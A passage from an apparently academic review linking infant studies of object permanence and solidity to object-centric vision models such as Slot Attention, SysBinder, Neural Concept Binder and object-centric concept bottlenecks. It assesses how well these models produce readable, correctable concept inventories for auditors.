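The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months do not yet understand object permanence. His main evidence was that they do not search for an attractive toy when someone covers it with a cloth, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) introduced a test that required no searching.

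The infants first habituated to a wooden screen, hinged to the floor like a drawbridge, that swung back and forth through 180 degrees. The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box, and then swung back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch to an identical stage where nothing blocked the screen.

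The impossible event repeated the motion the infants had habituated to, while the possible event used a new, shorter one. A baby who had forgotten the box and cared only about new motion should therefore look longer at the possible event. The 21 infants (average age 5 months and 12 days) looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of tests. For 22 other infants, the box stood beside the screen's path, so both events were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair.

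*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) extended the test to younger babies. The table shows average looking times in seconds.

| Group | Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4½ months, box present | 12 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| About 4½ months, no box | 12 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Under 4 months, box present, fast habituators | 9 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
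| Under 4 months, box present, slow habituators | 11 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| About 3½ months, toy present, fast habituators | 12 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| About 3½ months, toy present, slow habituators | 12 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The older infants clearly distinguished the two events. The younger ones did so only if they had habituated within six or seven showings. Baillargeon noticed this difference after collecting the data, which usually makes a result less reliable, but she found it again in a new group of infants, with a Mr Potato Head toy instead of the box. The slow habituators were also fussier during the tests. They may have lacked the expectation or just been tired.

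### Continuity and solidity

To pass the screen test, a baby must expect both that the box still exists and that one solid thing can't pass through another. *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) examined such expectations about hidden motion more systematically. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) describes the designs and reports new experiments.

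In one of the 1992 experiments, four-month-olds repeatedly watched an object fall behind a screen, and the experimenters then removed the screen to show where the object had landed. Next, the experimenters added a surface in the object's path. The object then appeared either on top of this surface, a new but possible position, or in its familiar position underneath, which it could not have reached. The infants looked longer at the familiar, impossible outcome. Infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a rolling object appeared on the far side of a barrier. To check that infants didn't simply prefer those displays, the researchers showed control groups the same final displays after physically possible events.

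*Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) gives the example of another experiment from the series, in which a ball was held above a gap in a surface. The baby had to consider both where the ball was going and whether it would fit through the gap.

Continuity also affects how many objects infants think there are. Spelke (1990) reviews an experiment in which four-month-olds saw an object pass behind one screen and, after a pause, an object come out from behind a second screen. Nothing had crossed the space between the screens. The infants then looked longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, as if they had inferred two objects from the gap in the path.

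Infants did not expect everything that adults do. Four-month-olds looked no longer when a falling object stopped in mid-air than when it came to rest on a surface. Six-month-olds were also indifferent when a rolling ball stopped for no visible reason just after it went out of sight. Spelke, Katz and colleagues found no sign at four or six months that infants expect a hidden object to continue smoothly in the same direction, and only weak signs at eight and ten months. A model could therefore represent objects as infants do and still predict poorly where a ball will end up.

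### Things that break, pour or lie in a heap

Spelke's 1990 paper traces these expectations to four principles, which she defines in terms of the visible points on surfaces:

- **Cohesion.** Two points can belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them.
- **Boundedness.** Two points can belong to different objects only if no such path links them.
- **Rigidity.** Infants interpret objects as moving rigidly whenever they can, so two surfaces that move differently belong to different objects.
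- **No action at a distance.** Infants interpret separated objects as moving independently whenever they can. If two surfaces move together and no gap between them is visible, they belong to one object.

Continuity follows from cohesion if infants see each point's motion as continuous, because points must stay connected for as long as an infant watches them. Solidity follows from boundedness, because two objects that passed through each other would have to share points.

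These principles do not separate every object in a scene. Spelke's example is a horse and rider, who touch and move together and therefore count as one object. A mug resting on a saucer would also count as one object until someone lifted it. In experiments cited by Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989), three-month-olds also treated two touching objects as a single unit, even when the objects differed in colour and texture. Infants need further knowledge to separate such objects, and Wagner and Carey (2003) note that infants can tell objects apart by kind at twelve months.

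Cohesion also implies that some things are not objects. When someone pours sand, the grains keep changing their neighbours, so they form no stable set of connected points. In *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*, Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) studied how eight-month-olds respond to rigid objects, flexible objects that hold together, and sand. In one test, the experimenters showed infants a pile of sand, hid it behind a screen, and poured a second pile behind a separate screen. When both screens were removed, the infants did not look longer at one pile than at two. According to Rips and Hespos (2015), infants can keep track of up to three hidden solid objects.

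Infants can also have difficulty with collections of pieces larger than grains. Chiang and Wynn (2000) found that eight-month-olds had difficulty following a collection of blocks, although they could follow a single object. Hespos (2011) lists piles of blocks and Cheerios, along with sand, as quantities that infants find hard to represent.

Cheries, Mitroff, Wynn and Scholl (2008) tested how infants respond to a minimal break, in which one object splits in two. Infants of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers, and then crawled to one of them. They usually chose the container with more crackers. This preference disappeared when the experimenter visibly broke one of the crackers in half, even though the researchers controlled for the total amount of cracker and for the movements. The result is especially useful because the infants had a reason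 to care which container held more, and the researchers measured where they crawled instead of how long they looked.

However, Hespos, Dora and colleagues (2012) found in an experiment with 88 infants that infants can notice a change in the amount of a substance (*Infants Make Quantity Discriminations for Substances*). Perhaps infants represent how much sand there is without representing each pile as an individual that persists. In *Physics for infants*, Hespos and vanMarle (2012) treat substances as a separate topic, alongside objects and number.

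An infant-like inventory might therefore need two kinds of entry, one for objects that can be counted and tracked and one for substances. Slot Attention does not distinguish between them, and can give a mug, the surface of a desk and a heap of spilled sugar one slot each.

Shadows are a harder case. In the previous section's example, a model could correctly join a mug and its shadow because the two share a position. Van de Walle (1998) points out that shadows break the rules for material objects. They jump from one surface to another without following a connected path, and two shadows can meet without blocking each other. Yet infants wrongly apply to shadows the principle that things affect each other only by contact. So infants do not divide the world exactly as adults do, and their division does not perfectly reflect how images form.

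### Searching and looking give different answers

Piaget's observations are well established. Infants under about nine months usually don't search for a fully hidden toy, and slightly older ones make the A-not-B error. After finding a toy several times at place A, they watch someone hide it at place B and still reach for A. Piaget took these failures to mean that infants don't yet think of an object as separate from the action that retrieves it.

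Baillargeon and colleagues give a different explanation for why young infants don't search for hidden objects. To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant must perform one action to make another possible, and infants begin to combine actions this way at about the age they begin to search. Forgetting seems a less likely cause, since infants in the screen experiment remembered the box for at least three seconds and perhaps as many as ten. Baillargeon and colleagues mention poor memory for locations, interference from earlier trials and difficulty stopping a repeated action as possible causes of older infants' errors.

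This explanation can't account for all the differences between the two methods. Spelke, Katz and colleagues point out that infants' actions and looking times suggest opposite orders of development. When infants track or reach for a moving object, they extend its path smoothly, as if they understood inertia, but they search in places the object could not have reached. Their looking times suggest that they know about continuity but not inertia. Spelke and her colleagues conclude that early actions are a poor guide to knowledge. Someone who gave more weight to action could use the same findings to question looking times instead.

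The gap between looking and searching also persists after children learn to combine actions. *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* reports that two-year-olds, who can search, fail to use solidity when they have to find an object, although infants a few months old look longer at violations of it. Auditing a model raises a similar problem, because an auditor may detect a distinction with one test and then find that it doesn't affect what the model does.

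### Surprise or familiarity?

Critics of the violation-of-expectation method object that infants may look longer at an impossible event for reasons unrelated to its impossibility. Haith (1998) argued that researchers were crediting infants with rich knowledge when simpler perceptual processes might explain their looking.

One version of this objection applies to the rotating-screen experiment. Infants who have not fully habituated to an event sometimes prefer to look at it over a new one. The impossible event contains the full swing they have been watching, so longer looking could reflect a preference for the familiar swing rather than surprise.

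In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tried to separate the two explanations. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a shorter swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. Every infant then saw all three events and a fourth, the shorter swing with no block. If impossibility attracts attention, infants should look longer at the impossible event, whichever event they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues instead concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked. Cashon and Cohen (2000) reached a similar conclusion with eight-month-olds.

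Baillargeon's 1987 results fit the familiarity account poorly in two respects. Infants who saw the swings without a box had just as much reason to prefer the familiar full swing, yet they looked equally at both swings. The account also predicts the strongest effect in infants who have not finished habituating, but at three and a half months the fast habituators preferred the impossible event and the slow ones, some of whom never met the habituation criterion, did not. However, these groups had only 9 and 12 fast habituators, and the account might still explain the behaviour of older infants.

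Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) replied with an experiment that left out habituation. Four-month-olds saw only test events, so they had no earlier displays to find familiar. They still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen or inside a narrow container. This is good evidence that habituation does not produce all such effects, although it doesn't show what caused the preference in the original screen experiment.

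The objection also applies less to some experiments than to others. Kellman and Spelke's inference relies on infants' preference for novelty, which critics accept, rather than on surprise, and the groups saw closely matched displays. The claim that infants see surfaces that move together as connected is therefore better supported than the claim that they are surprised when a screen passes through a box. The cracker experiment is also independent of the dispute over looking times.

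### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

By three or four months, when infants may already have these expectations, they have watched many things go out of sight and come back. Researchers can raise chicks, but not babies, without that experience. Spelke defends such comparisons between species in *Precis of What Babies Know*, arguing that other animals are probably more like us in their basic abstract concepts than in the details of what they sense.

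Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers with screens for walls. For four days, each of eight chicks saw one virtual object moving around an empty virtual room, and nothing ever hid it. Chicks become attached to such an object and try to return to it, so they have a reason to search for it.

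In the tests, two virtual screens rose from the floor. The object either moved behind one of them or stayed still while a screen slid over it and carried it to the side. When the object had moved, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the first minute after it disappeared. When the screen had moved, seven of the eight did. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so the researchers could assess each chick separately.

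A second experiment gave some chicks false evidence. Four lived in a natural world, where the object always reappeared from behind the screen that had hidden it. For four others, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen. The two worlds were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events. But in the tests, all eight went mainly to the screen that had hidden the object.

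A learner that only picked up the regularities in its experience should have learned the unnatural rule. Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some conclusions over others) towards object permanence. They suggest that this bias could develop before birth from waves of spontaneous activity that move across the retina as connected patches, together with a learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire in close succession.

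The second experiment may have a simpler explanation, which is that the chicks went to wherever they last saw the object. The trials with a moving screen make this less likely, because the object disappeared in the middle of the room. But a chick could also pass those trials by following the screen that had covered the object.

Experience also matters. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that moved discontinuously in plain sight developed impaired object permanence. To develop it normally, chicks apparently need to see objects move along smooth, continuous paths, but not to see them disappear and return. This requirement allows a more precise comparison with machines than asking whether object knowledge is innate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that a learner can't recover the factors behind unlabelled images unless it has suitable built-in preferences.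 In chicks, those preferences concern paths through space and time, whereas the original Slot Attention model processes one still image at a time.

### What an infant-like representation would include

The table lists the infant findings as requirements for a model. It omits names such as "mug" and properties such as "red" because none of these expectations depends on them.

| Property | What it would mean for the mug | Evidence from infants |
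|---|---|---|
| Unity through motion | Parts that move together form one object, even if their colours differ. | Rod and speckled shape, 4 months |
| Separation | A visible gap or independent motion divides the mug from the lamp. | Separated objects, 3 months |
| Completion | A moving mug continues behind the book that partly hides it. | Rod behind a block, 4 months |
| Permanence | The mug still exists, in the same place, when a screen hides it. | Rotating screen, some infants at 3½ months |
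| Continuity | The mug can't get from one place to another without following a connected path. | Two screens, 4 months |
| Solidity | The mug can't pass through the desk. | Rolling object and barrier, 2½ months |
| Cohesion | A mug that shatters is no longer one object to follow, and spilled sugar never was one. | Sand, 8 months; broken crackers, 10 and 12 months |
| Contact | The mug moves the book only by touching it. | Experiments by Leslie (1984), which Baillargeon and colleagues cite |

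## The view that built-in objects give a readable list of concepts

The infant studies describe objects by how they move and persist. An auditor would also want to read each object's colour, shape and kind from the model, and some researchers argue that this is easiest when the model has already divided the scene into objects. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, call objects "a natural and intuitive abstraction for visual reasoning". *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* calls the premise that scenes consist of objects "a powerful inductive bias".

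A list of concepts for a whole picture might contain "red", "blue", "mug" and "book" without recording which thing is red. A list with one row per object shows an auditor which colour belongs to which object. Separate rows also keep the inventory short. In CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes that much of this research relies on, every object has one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. These make 96 combinations, but the inventory needs only 15 values. An auditor who knows what those values mean can read the description of any object, including one with a combination that never appeared in training.

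Built-in structure could also make an audit more reliable. Researchers look for concepts in an ordinary vision model by training probes, which may detect information that the model never uses. A model with an explicit list can pass that list to its later steps. If those steps receive nothing else, the list contains all the information they can use, and editing it changes the input to every later decision.

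### Splitting a slot into blocks

Slots alone do not provide a readable list of concepts. A slot that covers only a mug still spreads the mug's colour, shape and position over a single vector, with no entry that means "red". Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) call this "an entangled vector" in *Neural Systematic Binder* and point out that an object with a new combination of familiar properties would produce an unfamiliar slot.

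Their method, SysBinder, builds each slot out of *M* shorter vectors called blocks, and each block should end up holding one property. A round begins as in Slot Attention: the slots compete for patches, and slot *j* collects a weighted mean *u*ⱼ. SysBinder then cuts *u*ⱼ into *M* equal segments and updates each block from its own segment, with a separate small network for each block position *m*:

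*s*ⱼₘ ← GRUₘ(*s*ⱼₘ, *u*ⱼₘ)

Next comes a bottleneck. Each block position has a "concept memory", a set of learned vectors *c*ₘₖ that all slots share. SysBinder replaces the block with a weighted average of these vectors:

*s*ⱼₘ ← Σₖ *p*ₖ *c*ₘₖ

The weights *p*ₖ are a softmax of the dot products *s*ⱼₘ · *c*ₘₖ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of a block. The model is trained to reconstruct the image, as in the original Slot Attention model, without labels that assign colour to one block and shape to another. The separation presumably arises because a small memory can cover eight colours more easily than the 24 combinations of eight colours and three shapes.

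To check whether blocks match properties, Singh, Kim and Ahn trained a classifier to predict each property from the slots, and measured how much it relied on each block. Suppose that *r* lists the shares of a block's importance that go to each of *K* properties. The block's disentanglement score is

*D* = 1 − *H*(*r*)

where *H* is the entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base *K*. A block that matters for only one property scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With three properties and shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.64. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula in the other direction and is high when a single block carries everything about a property.

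SysBinder nearly doubled both scores compared with earlier models on two sets of rendered scenes, and also separated properties on a third set with heavily textured objects. When Singh, Kim and Ahn swapped the colour blocks of two objects and redrew the scene, the objects exchanged colours and kept their other properties. Removing the concept memory barely changed how well the model segmented objects or how much information the slots held about them, but it lowered both scores considerably, so the memory helps to sort the information within a slot. Singh, Kim and Ahn describe absolute performance as "still far from perfect".

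The inventory depends on the chosen number of blocks, as well as the number of slots. Objects in the simplest data set, CLEVR-Easy, differ only in colour, shape and position, yet four blocks gave poor scores and the main experiments used eight. An auditor should therefore expect several blocks to carry the same property, or some to carry nothing useful.

Gandhi and colleagues object that dividing a slot uniformly into blocks may not suit the properties. Their LinSlot model treats a slot as the sum of one contribution from each property, so adding a fixed "red to blue" vector to any red object's slot should turn the object blue. They prove that the blocks can be recovered, up to their order and a constant shift, if the slots are already fixed and certain other conditions hold. One condition is that no property has exactly as many values as there are combinations of two other properties' values.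 Otherwise, a model could presumably mistake the six combinations of three shapes and two sizes for one property with six values. They report better disentanglement than earlier methods on several data sets.

Neither method can recover information that the slot has already lost, and *Lost in the Slots* documented such losses for category and position. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) adds that slot models group regions well but are arguably worse at tying complex attributes, such as texture, to the right object.

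### From blocks to codes

A block is still a vector of continuous numbers, which is hard for people to interpret and can leak information beyond the property the block is supposed to hold. *Neural Concept Binder*, by Stammer, Wüst, Steinmann and Kersting, describes a system that replaces each block with a discrete code.

The researchers first trained SysBinder on unlabelled images, with 8 blocks per slot for CLEVR-Easy and 16 for CLEVR. They then ran it on pictures of single objects and kept the slot with the highest attention value in each. This rule agreed with the true object masks in 99.45% of 2,000 pictures. Next, they grouped the block vectors separately for each block position using HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and does not require the number of groups in advance. Each group became a concept, such as H2 for the second group in block H. They stored the group's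 average and some typical members, each paired with the group's number.

To describe a new object, the system matches each of the object's blocks to the closest stored vector. In an invented example, the store for block H contains (1.0, 0.2) for H1, (0.8, 0.4) for H2 and (0.1, 0.9) for H3. The red mug's block is (0.85, 0.35). Its distances from the three are 0.21, 0.07 and 0.93, so it gets the nearest code, H2. The lookup returns the nearest code even for an object unlike anything in the store, so an auditor can't infer from a familiar code that the object is familiar.

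A person can inspect the codes in four ways.

| Type of inspection | Question | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | What are examples of H2? | Stored examples, or other pictures with the same code |
| Comparative | Why is this H2 and not H1? | Examples of both concepts |
| Interventional | What if this object were H1? | The picture redrawn after a stored H1 block replaces the object's own |
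| Similarity | Which concepts are close to H2? | Distances between the stored vectors |

The interventional method can reveal the most about what a block means, because it changes one block and leaves the rest alone. In one CLEVR-Easy model, replacing block 2 with a block from another concept changed the object's shape, but replacing it with another example of the same concept did not. This test only shows how the decoder uses a code. A classifier trained on the same codes might use them differently. The similarity method can expose faults in the blocks. If two stored vectors are close but their examples look unrelated to a person, SysBinder has probably not separated the properties well.

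### Correcting the store

People can also delete or add concepts, as well as merge duplicate codes. If someone deletes H2, the mug's code becomes H1, the next closest. Deleting a single misplaced example works the same way. To add a concept, a person collects objects that show it and stores their block vectors under a new number. If the blocks themselves are faulty, these edits aren't enough, and someone has to train SysBinder further.

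Stammer and colleagues tested such edits on position, which has no natural groups because it varies continuously. A simulated user found the block that mostly held position, and either merged its concepts into "left" and "right" or replaced them all with chosen examples of the two. After either edit, a classifier could easily recover which half of the picture an object was in. The experiment used only one trained model.

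The list of stored concepts can be long. Most blocks had up to 20 concepts on CLEVR-Easy and up to 50 on CLEVR. A few had far more, and some of these held no useful information while others encoded position. With 16 blocks, an auditor might have to read hundreds of entries for objects that have only 15 property values besides their positions. Many entries would then have to be duplicates, which makes the inventory harder to read even if every entry is accurate.

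### How much the codes preserve

Reducing an object to a few codes could discard most of what the slot contained. The continuous SysBinder representation has 2,048 numbers per object, whereas Neural Concept Binder outputs at most 16 codes. To measure the loss, Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to predict properties such as colour and shape from each representation. The table shows the trees' average accuracy in per cent after training on 2,000 or 20 labelled objects.

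| Representation | CLEVR-Easy, 2,000 | CLEVR-Easy, 20 | CLEVR, 2,000 | CLEVR, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBinder, continuous values | 99.8 | 64.9 | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| SysBinder, nearest vector in its own memory | 92.5 | 62.6 | 86.2 | 49.8 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 99.0 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 88.6 |

The codes lost little and were much easier to learn from with few labels. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of classifier, since a decision tree trained on 20 examples can easily split on an irrelevant number among 2,048. The second row is a fairer comparison because those codes are also discrete. It suggests that the separate clustering step matters and that rounding SysBinder's output is not enough. The scores do not cover position.

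High accuracy here also doesn't mean that a person can read the codes, because a decision tree can learn that H1, H2 and C9 all indicate red. The test measures whether the information is present in a convenient form, which is necessary for readability but not sufficient.

Stammer and colleagues then tried a task in which a single mistake can prevent a correct solution. In CLEVR-Sudoku, pictures of objects replace the digits of a Sudoku, so that every 1 might be a yellow sphere. A decision tree learns which codes correspond to which digits from up to ten example pictures per digit, and an ordinary Sudoku program solves the resulting grid. With 30 empty cells, the tree has to classify all 51 remaining pictures correctly.

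The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Digits depend on shape and colour in the CLEVR-Easy version, and also on size and material in the CLEVR version.

| Source of the concepts | CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | CLEVR, 1 example | CLEVR, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True properties | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slot Attention trained with property labels | 35.2 | 44.4 | 54.9 | 77.7 |
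| SysBinder, nearest vector in its own memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 6.1 | 63.2 | 0.01 | 38.2 |
| The same, corrected by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 61.8 | 1.1 | 27.8 |
| The same, corrected by a simulated human | 54.4 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 49.0 |

Averaged over the two versions, Neural Concept Binder solved about half the puzzles with ten examples. That is impressive for concepts learned without labels, especially as the labelled model did worse on CLEVR-Easy. But the standard deviation across the three training runs was about 27 percentage points in both versions. On CLEVR, the tree misclassified 4.5% of pictures on average. If those errors had been spread evenly, only about 10% of puzzles would have had 51 correct pictures, so the errors must have been concentrated, and some runs probably had much worse codes than others. An auditor who approved the codes from one run would therefore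 have little reason to trust those from another.

### Who made the corrections

An automated procedure made the corrections in the last two rows. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, first listed the properties visible in a set of pictures and then described each stored example. The procedure deleted a concept if its examples had no property in common, and merged two concepts if their examples shared a property.

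This helped when the Sudoku solver had few examples, but on CLEVR with ten examples it cut the share of solved puzzles from 38.2% to 27.8%. Stammer and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistent descriptions, which led the procedure to delete or merge too much. A current model would probably describe such simple objects better. But any unreliable corrector, human or machine, could cause the same problem, because edits to the store take effect whether or not they are correct.

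The "simulated human" was another decision tree, trained to predict the true properties from the codes. The researchers deleted the codes that were unimportant to its predictions. This procedure involved no example pictures and no merging. The improvement from 38.2% to 49.0% therefore shows that well-chosen deletions can help, but it is not evidence that people could choose them by looking at examples. When Stammer and colleagues also excluded models whose blocks looked faulty under similarity inspection, the figure rose to 72.7%. On these scenes, rejecting models improved the result more than editing the remaining ones did.

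### Reading a classifier's rule

Codes are most useful to an auditor if they help explain a decision. CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of rendered scenes in three classes, each defined by a rule about the objects in its scenes. Stammer and colleagues trained a neural network to classify these scenes from the codes alone. Its accuracy was more than 95%, about the same as that of a network that used concepts learned with labels.

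To find the codes behind its decisions, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. They added up each code's contributions over the images of a class and kept the codes whose totals were above a threshold. The table gives the results for a version of the task in which each rule concerns one object. The numbers in labels such as "gray 1" and "gray 2" distinguish codes with the same apparent meaning.

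| True rule | Important codes | What their examples showed | Human interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | C4, H5, K5, O13, P6 | Gray 1; red or gray 2; large; gray 3; gray 4 | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | B4, D4, H1, I1, K1 | Cube; small 1; small 2; small 3; small 4 | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | B1, C7, H4, O1, P2 | Sphere; blue 1; blue 2; small or blue 3; blue 4, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

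For the first class, four of the five codes indicate gray. One of them, H5, also indicates red, so a person has to use the other codes to work out that gray is meant. None of the five indicates a cube, and the resulting interpretation leaves out the shape. The other two interpretations also miss one property each, metal in the second and large in the third.

These omissions could have two causes. The classifier may have used shape through codes that fell below the threshold, in which case the interpretation is incomplete. Or it may have ignored shape, because "large" and "gray" might usually have been enough to tell the three classes apart. In that case the interpretation is accurate, and the audit has found a real gap between the classifier's rule and the intended one. Showing the classifier a large gray sphere would help to decide between these explanations. An auditor would still need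 to run this experiment, but the list of codes makes it easier to think of than an undivided vector would.

Even a rule in familiar words can be wrong. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) describes another CLEVR-Hans3 task, in which the true rule was "small metal cube and small metal sphere". Given ten positive and ten negative pictures, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL produced the rule "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder" (one or the other but not both), which fitted all but one of the pictures.

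### Removing a misleading colour

Stammer and colleagues also tested whether a person could use the codes to remove a shortcut. The intended rule for the first class did not involve colour, but every large cube in that class's training images was gray. In the test images, large cubes could be any colour. The classifier scored 99.2% on images with the same bias as the training set and 79.3% on the test images, so it had evidently learned to rely on gray.

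They tried two remedies. In the first, they marked the gray codes as irrelevant and retrained the classifier with a penalty whenever its explanations depended on them. In the second, they set the gray codes to zero and retrained the classifier on the remaining codes. Both greatly reduced the effect of the bias. The second worked better and is simpler, since it requires no change to the training method.

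This is the best evidence for the view that built-in objects make a model correctable. The inventory contained the misleading concept, and removing it changed the classifier's behaviour as intended. But the researchers already knew that gray was the problem, and they tested the remedies on only one trained model. Such a correction could also go wrong, because the explanation table shows that removing only C4 would leave three other codes for gray, and removing H5 would also remove information about red.

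### Adding a few labels

Designers can attach names to codes during training instead of working out what unlabelled codes mean. In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) start with Slot Attention and give each property its own group of numbers within a slot. A small part of the training set has property labels, and the model learns from the rest by reconstruction. During training, the system moves capacity from properties it predicts well to those it predicts badly.

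With labels for 1% of the CLEVR training images (700 images) and features from a pretrained network, the model identified size with 94.4% accuracy but colour with only 36.7%. With labels for 15%, colour accuracy rose to 84.6%. The labels also protected against the bias in CLEVR-Hans3, where an ordinary image network scored 100% on the training images but 70.3% on the test images. Tiwari and colleagues passed their concepts to a separate program that learns logical rules. With 5% of the labels, this program scored 98.2% on the training images and 97.0% on the test images.

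Labels thus solve much of the naming problem, and a few can be enough for simple scenes. But the named part of the inventory contains only distinctions that someone thought to label, so an auditor looking for unexpected concepts gets less help from it than from Neural Concept Binder's clusters. The designer also still has to set the maximum number of slots in advance.

### Object lists for photographs

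Earlier concept bottlenecks that represent objects separately, including some for agents that learn to play games, worked only with artificial images. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues extend the idea to photographs with Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks (OCB). OCB combines pretrained models instead of using slots, and trains only the final step.

An object finder proposes boxes around things in the photograph. OCB discards boxes that are very small, nearly as large as the photograph, or low in confidence, and when two boxes overlap heavily it keeps the one with the higher confidence score. It then cuts out up to *k* boxes and resizes them. A method called SpLiCE describes the whole photograph and each cut-out with a short weighted list of words from a fixed vocabulary. OCB combines these lists and passes them to a linear classifier, which multiplies each concept's value by a weight and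 adds up the results.

To test it, the researchers created COCOLogic from the COCO photographs, which come with human labels for the objects. Each of its ten classes has a logical rule. "Empty Seat", for example, requires a couch or chair and no person, and "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of cat, dog and bird.

| Model | Accuracy on COCOLogic (%) |
|---|---|
| Concepts for the whole photograph only | 58.8 |
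| The same, with as many active concepts as OCB | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM, a general-purpose object finder | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN, an object finder trained on COCO | 68.8 |

The second row shows that OCB does not do better merely because its list is longer. The difference between the last two rows is more troubling, because Mask R-CNN learned to find objects from human labels for COCO, and COCOLogic defines its classes with the same object categories. With SAM, which did not have this advantage, OCB gained only 2.4 percentage points over the longer whole-photograph list, compared with 8.8 with Mask R-CNN. Most of the improvement from 58.8% to 68.8% therefore depends on an object finder already trained on human labels for the relevant categories.

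The uneven class sizes also limit the result. "Occupied Interior" has 8,252 images, "Animal Meets Traffic" has 24, and the five largest classes contain about 98% of all images. Overall accuracy is therefore almost no guide to performance on the rare classes, some of which have the most complicated rules.

The readable names also come from human language. SpLiCE relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so OCB's entries are already words. Readers don't have to interpret a code such as H5, but a familiar word may still be the wrong description. Steinmann and colleagues found that small cut-outs sometimes produced noisy concepts. They also cite research in which concepts from vision-language models agreed poorly with experts' annotations, even though the models performed well.

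### A short list or a traceable one

OCB can combine its lists in several ways. The most transparent is to place them side by side, so that every concept stays linked to a particular object. With a vocabulary of *C* words and *k* objects, this gives the classifier (*k* + 1) × *C* inputs. Adding the lists together gives only *C* inputs, however many objects there are.

Adding them also brings back the binding problem that separate objects were supposed to solve. A red mug beside a blue book gives the same sum as a blue mug beside a red book, even though the system has separated the objects.

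With three objects, the summed list reached 68.8% on COCOLogic and the traceable list 66.3%. With ten objects, the figures were 65.4% and 60.2%. Steinmann and colleagues suggest that the traceable list's greater length makes the linear classifier harder to train, and that traceability may be worth a small loss in performance. It probably is for an audit, but the 68.8% result came from the summed list, where a person can't tell from the classifier's input which object a concept belongs to.

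A later test makes the result look weaker still. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) report that the original classes allowed shortcuts, such as recognising one class from the presence of a bowl. They revised the set of ten rules, keeping some of the originals, and let several rules apply to the same image. They also added "near-boundary" images, which narrowly fail a rule. For example, if a rule requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza, an image with all three is near the boundary. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights positive and negative images equally, and accuracy on near-boundary images alone.

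| Source of the concepts | Final step | Balanced accuracy (%) | Near-boundary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Small neural network | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| True object labels | Linear | 94.0 | 44.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | Linear | 88.8 | 42.0 |
| None (ordinary image network) | – | 86.8 | 40.5 |
| OCB | Linear | 85.8 | 31.2 |
| CLIP concepts for the whole photograph | Linear | 84.7 | 28.1 |

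OCB did slightly better than a model that used concepts for the whole photograph, but worse than an ordinary network with no readable concepts. On near-boundary images, it did worse than guessing. Its high overall score came from easy images, where the presence of the relevant objects was usually enough to determine the right answer.

Some of the difficulty comes from the linear final step, which designers choose because people can read its weights. For example, suppose the rule is "either a dog or a car, but not both". A dog adds *a* to the score, a car adds *b*, and the classifier accepts an image when the score exceeds *t*. It must reject an image with neither, so *t* is at least 0. It must accept a dog alone and a car alone, so *a* and *b* both exceed *t*. Then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the classifier wrongly accepts an image with both. No choice of weights avoids this, which is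 why even a perfect list of objects gave only 44.1% with a linear classifier. A small neural network raised that to 94.3% but is harder to read. For OCB, the same change made almost no difference (31.3%), so its concepts were also too inaccurate for the task.

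## The view that objects can be found without slots

Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks uses a pretrained object finder instead of slots to cut objects out of the photograph. Some researchers would drop slots altogether. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, now separate them well enough for a system to encode each one separately. Li and colleagues suggest that vision models may not need a separate object-finding module, since large pretrained models already represent which image patches belong to the same object.

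A segmentation model produces a list of regions that an auditor can look at, but the grouping inside a vision model is spread over its patch vectors until someone extracts it.

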